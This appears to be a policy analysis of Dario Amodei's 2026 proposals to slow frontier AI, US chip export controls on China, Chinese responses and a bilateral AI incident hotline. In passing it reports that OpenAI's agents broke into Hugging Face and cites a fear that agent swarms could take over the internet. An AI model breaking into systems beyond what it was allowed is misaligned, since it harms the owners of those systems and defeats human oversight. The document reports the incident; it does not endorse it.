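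How much this matters depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* points out that much of the case for controls assumes superintelligence is near. A lead that shrinks after 2028 is worth a lot if the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, but much less if they are in the late 2030s, when China may have a chip industry that American rules can't restrict.

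### Where China comes into Amodei's proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, after two developments persuaded him that the industry should slow down. AI was speeding up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. By "pacing" he meant giving companies and outside evaluators time to make models safe and check them, not halting training.

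He followed it in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The table shows which of his proposals need China's agreement.

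| Proposal | Who would slow down or accept checks | Does it need China's agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic now, and other frontier companies if governments require it | No |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries | No |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian countries | Yes |
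| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic now, and other frontier companies if Congress requires it | No |
| A full pause | All the leading countries | Yes, and others must be able to verify it |

The last row comes from remarks Amodei made in early December. He would support a pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He also doubted that such an agreement would last, and preferred a mix of measures to slow AI worldwide, including national regulation and chip export controls (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*).

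Amodei wants American companies to slow down before China has promised anything, and he wants chip controls to stop China from catching up while they do. In September he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wrote that his measures could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". In November he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he backed the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

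In Gan's simulations, the follower gets closer when the leader is careful. Amodei hopes the United States can slow down and still finish further ahead. That is a lot to expect, because the controls would have to delay China more than caution delays the United States.

The time lost to a speed limit depends on how long a wait it requires. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of models by the full 90 days, the delay over two generations would be about six months, the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, it would be only four weeks. The actual delay would be smaller in both cases, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new American models to distill.

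### Whether American developers have used their lead

In 2026, OpenAI paused some training after the break-in and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, but the timing doesn't suggest that a comfortable lead led them to hold back. By UK AISI's measure, open models were further behind on cybersecurity in 2025, when OpenAI loosened its rule on releasing dangerous models, than in August 2026, when OpenAI paused. OpenAI seems to have become more careful because of an accident, while its lead was shrinking. This evidence covers only one company and one measure of the gap, so it can't rule out that a longer lead would help.

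Companies can also use a lead for things other than safety. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders time to repair software, which is close to what supporters of controls hope for. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also mentions a report that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, to carry out offensive cyber operations. A government may have good reasons for such operations, but they don't give anyone more time to make AI safe.

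Companies also have commercial reasons not to slow down. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' comparison of the two countries' strategies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he wrote. Karpf doubts that such companies should set their own pace, however sincere their leaders are.

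The most likely way to get American developers to spend a lead on safety is a rule that binds all of them, because no company gains by waiting alone while another American company is weeks behind. Amodei accepts this, and writes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and will need government support. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who could check whether a company keeps to a limit. The three chip bills before Congress restrict what China can buy or service, but they don't require American developers to use the extra time for safety. If Congress passed all three without also limiting how fast American developers can move, those developers would have more time before China caught up but would still be competing with each other.

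The politics make that outcome fairly likely. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) attacks Amodei for wanting to slow American AI at all. He sides with President Trump, who had been posting about the importance of winning. People who support chip controls in order to win won't necessarily support a speed limit afterwards.

### Beijing's reply and who gains

Two days after Amodei's September essay, China's Foreign Ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

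Chinese specialists gave more detailed objections in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's business from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that companies have strong incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is, because this raises their political importance and value. A state newspaper chose these critics, but Americans have made similar points. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

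Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls because they hold back companies that compete with it on price. It has pressed for them in Congress, where Chhabra (2025) testified for the company that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the speed limit, according to Parekh, which suggests that the limit didn't frighten investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

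Some of the company's choices have cost it money, however. It postponed a training run, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company majority-owned by firms based in China, wherever the customer is. The company may well believe its argument and also profit from it. The same is true of the people in Shanghai who said more chips would make Chinese AI safer. Both arguments lead to the policy that suits the people making them. That doesn't make either argument wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

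Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it, and asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. China's reaction matters because in some of the racing models described earlier, greater hostility can undo the benefit of a longer lead. We can't use those models to predict how hostile China would become.

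### What controls do to trust

Slowing one side could also make it harder for both to slow down together later. Graylin reports that people in Shanghai were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. He thinks the controls do hamper China's frontier laboratories, but that each further tightening achieves less and damages trust more.

It's easy to see where the doubts come from. American rules on chips for China changed several times in 2025 and 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two of its newest models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. In November the department issued its rule on data centres abroad days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to Rhodium Group. Mowshowitz, in *On The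 Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls, as Amodei does, but doesn't think an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

SemiAnalysis gives a different reason to doubt mutual restraint, arguing that Beijing won't restrain its developers. If so, controls sacrifice little, because there was no agreement to lose. Graylin's account supports this in part. He found Chinese regulators focused on political content, and he expects proposals about loss of control to fail, while proposals to stop criminals from misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons might succeed. A shared slowdown would help most against loss of control, so his account is discouraging for anyone who mainly fears that danger.

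Beijing does have the means to restrain its developers, though. It can already keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, and in 2026 it was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models to protect a valuable technology. It could presumably also impose limits for safety if it came to see losing control of AI as a threat to itself. Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on AI safety at the conference "could have been written by me". The speech doesn't bind Chinese developers, but it weakens the claim that Beijing will never act.

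Neither country is ready to check that the other has slowed down. CAISI can't demand models from American companies, and nobody in China seems to have the authority to demand them from Chinese ones. Amodei reasonably insists on verification, but neither government could currently provide it, whatever it did about chips.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump hosted Xi in Washington in late September 2026. Triolo had expected the two governments to discuss limits and regulation for frontier models for the first time at the meeting. According to Amodei, who welcomed both steps, the governments established a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation.

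The agreement is modest, since a hotline doesn't slow AI development or require tests. But the two governments reached it while American chip controls were in force, and less than two weeks after Beijing accused Amodei of fearmongering, so controls evidently don't rule out every kind of cooperation. It may be harder to get China to accept limits on its best models while the United States is trying to keep it behind.

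The hotline's value will depend on what companies tell their own governments. After the Hugging Face break-in, American officials could not have told Beijing whose agents were responsible until OpenAI found out, which took more than a week. Neither government can tell the other about incidents that companies don't report.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. The clearest proposal Graylin heard in Shanghai was for a shared list of incident types, a common report form, agreed thresholds for urgency, and tests that each country would accept from the other. Its supporters pointed to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules to keep American and Soviet naval ships from colliding or provoking each other. The two navies went on competing, and each could follow the rules without trusting the other's intentions.
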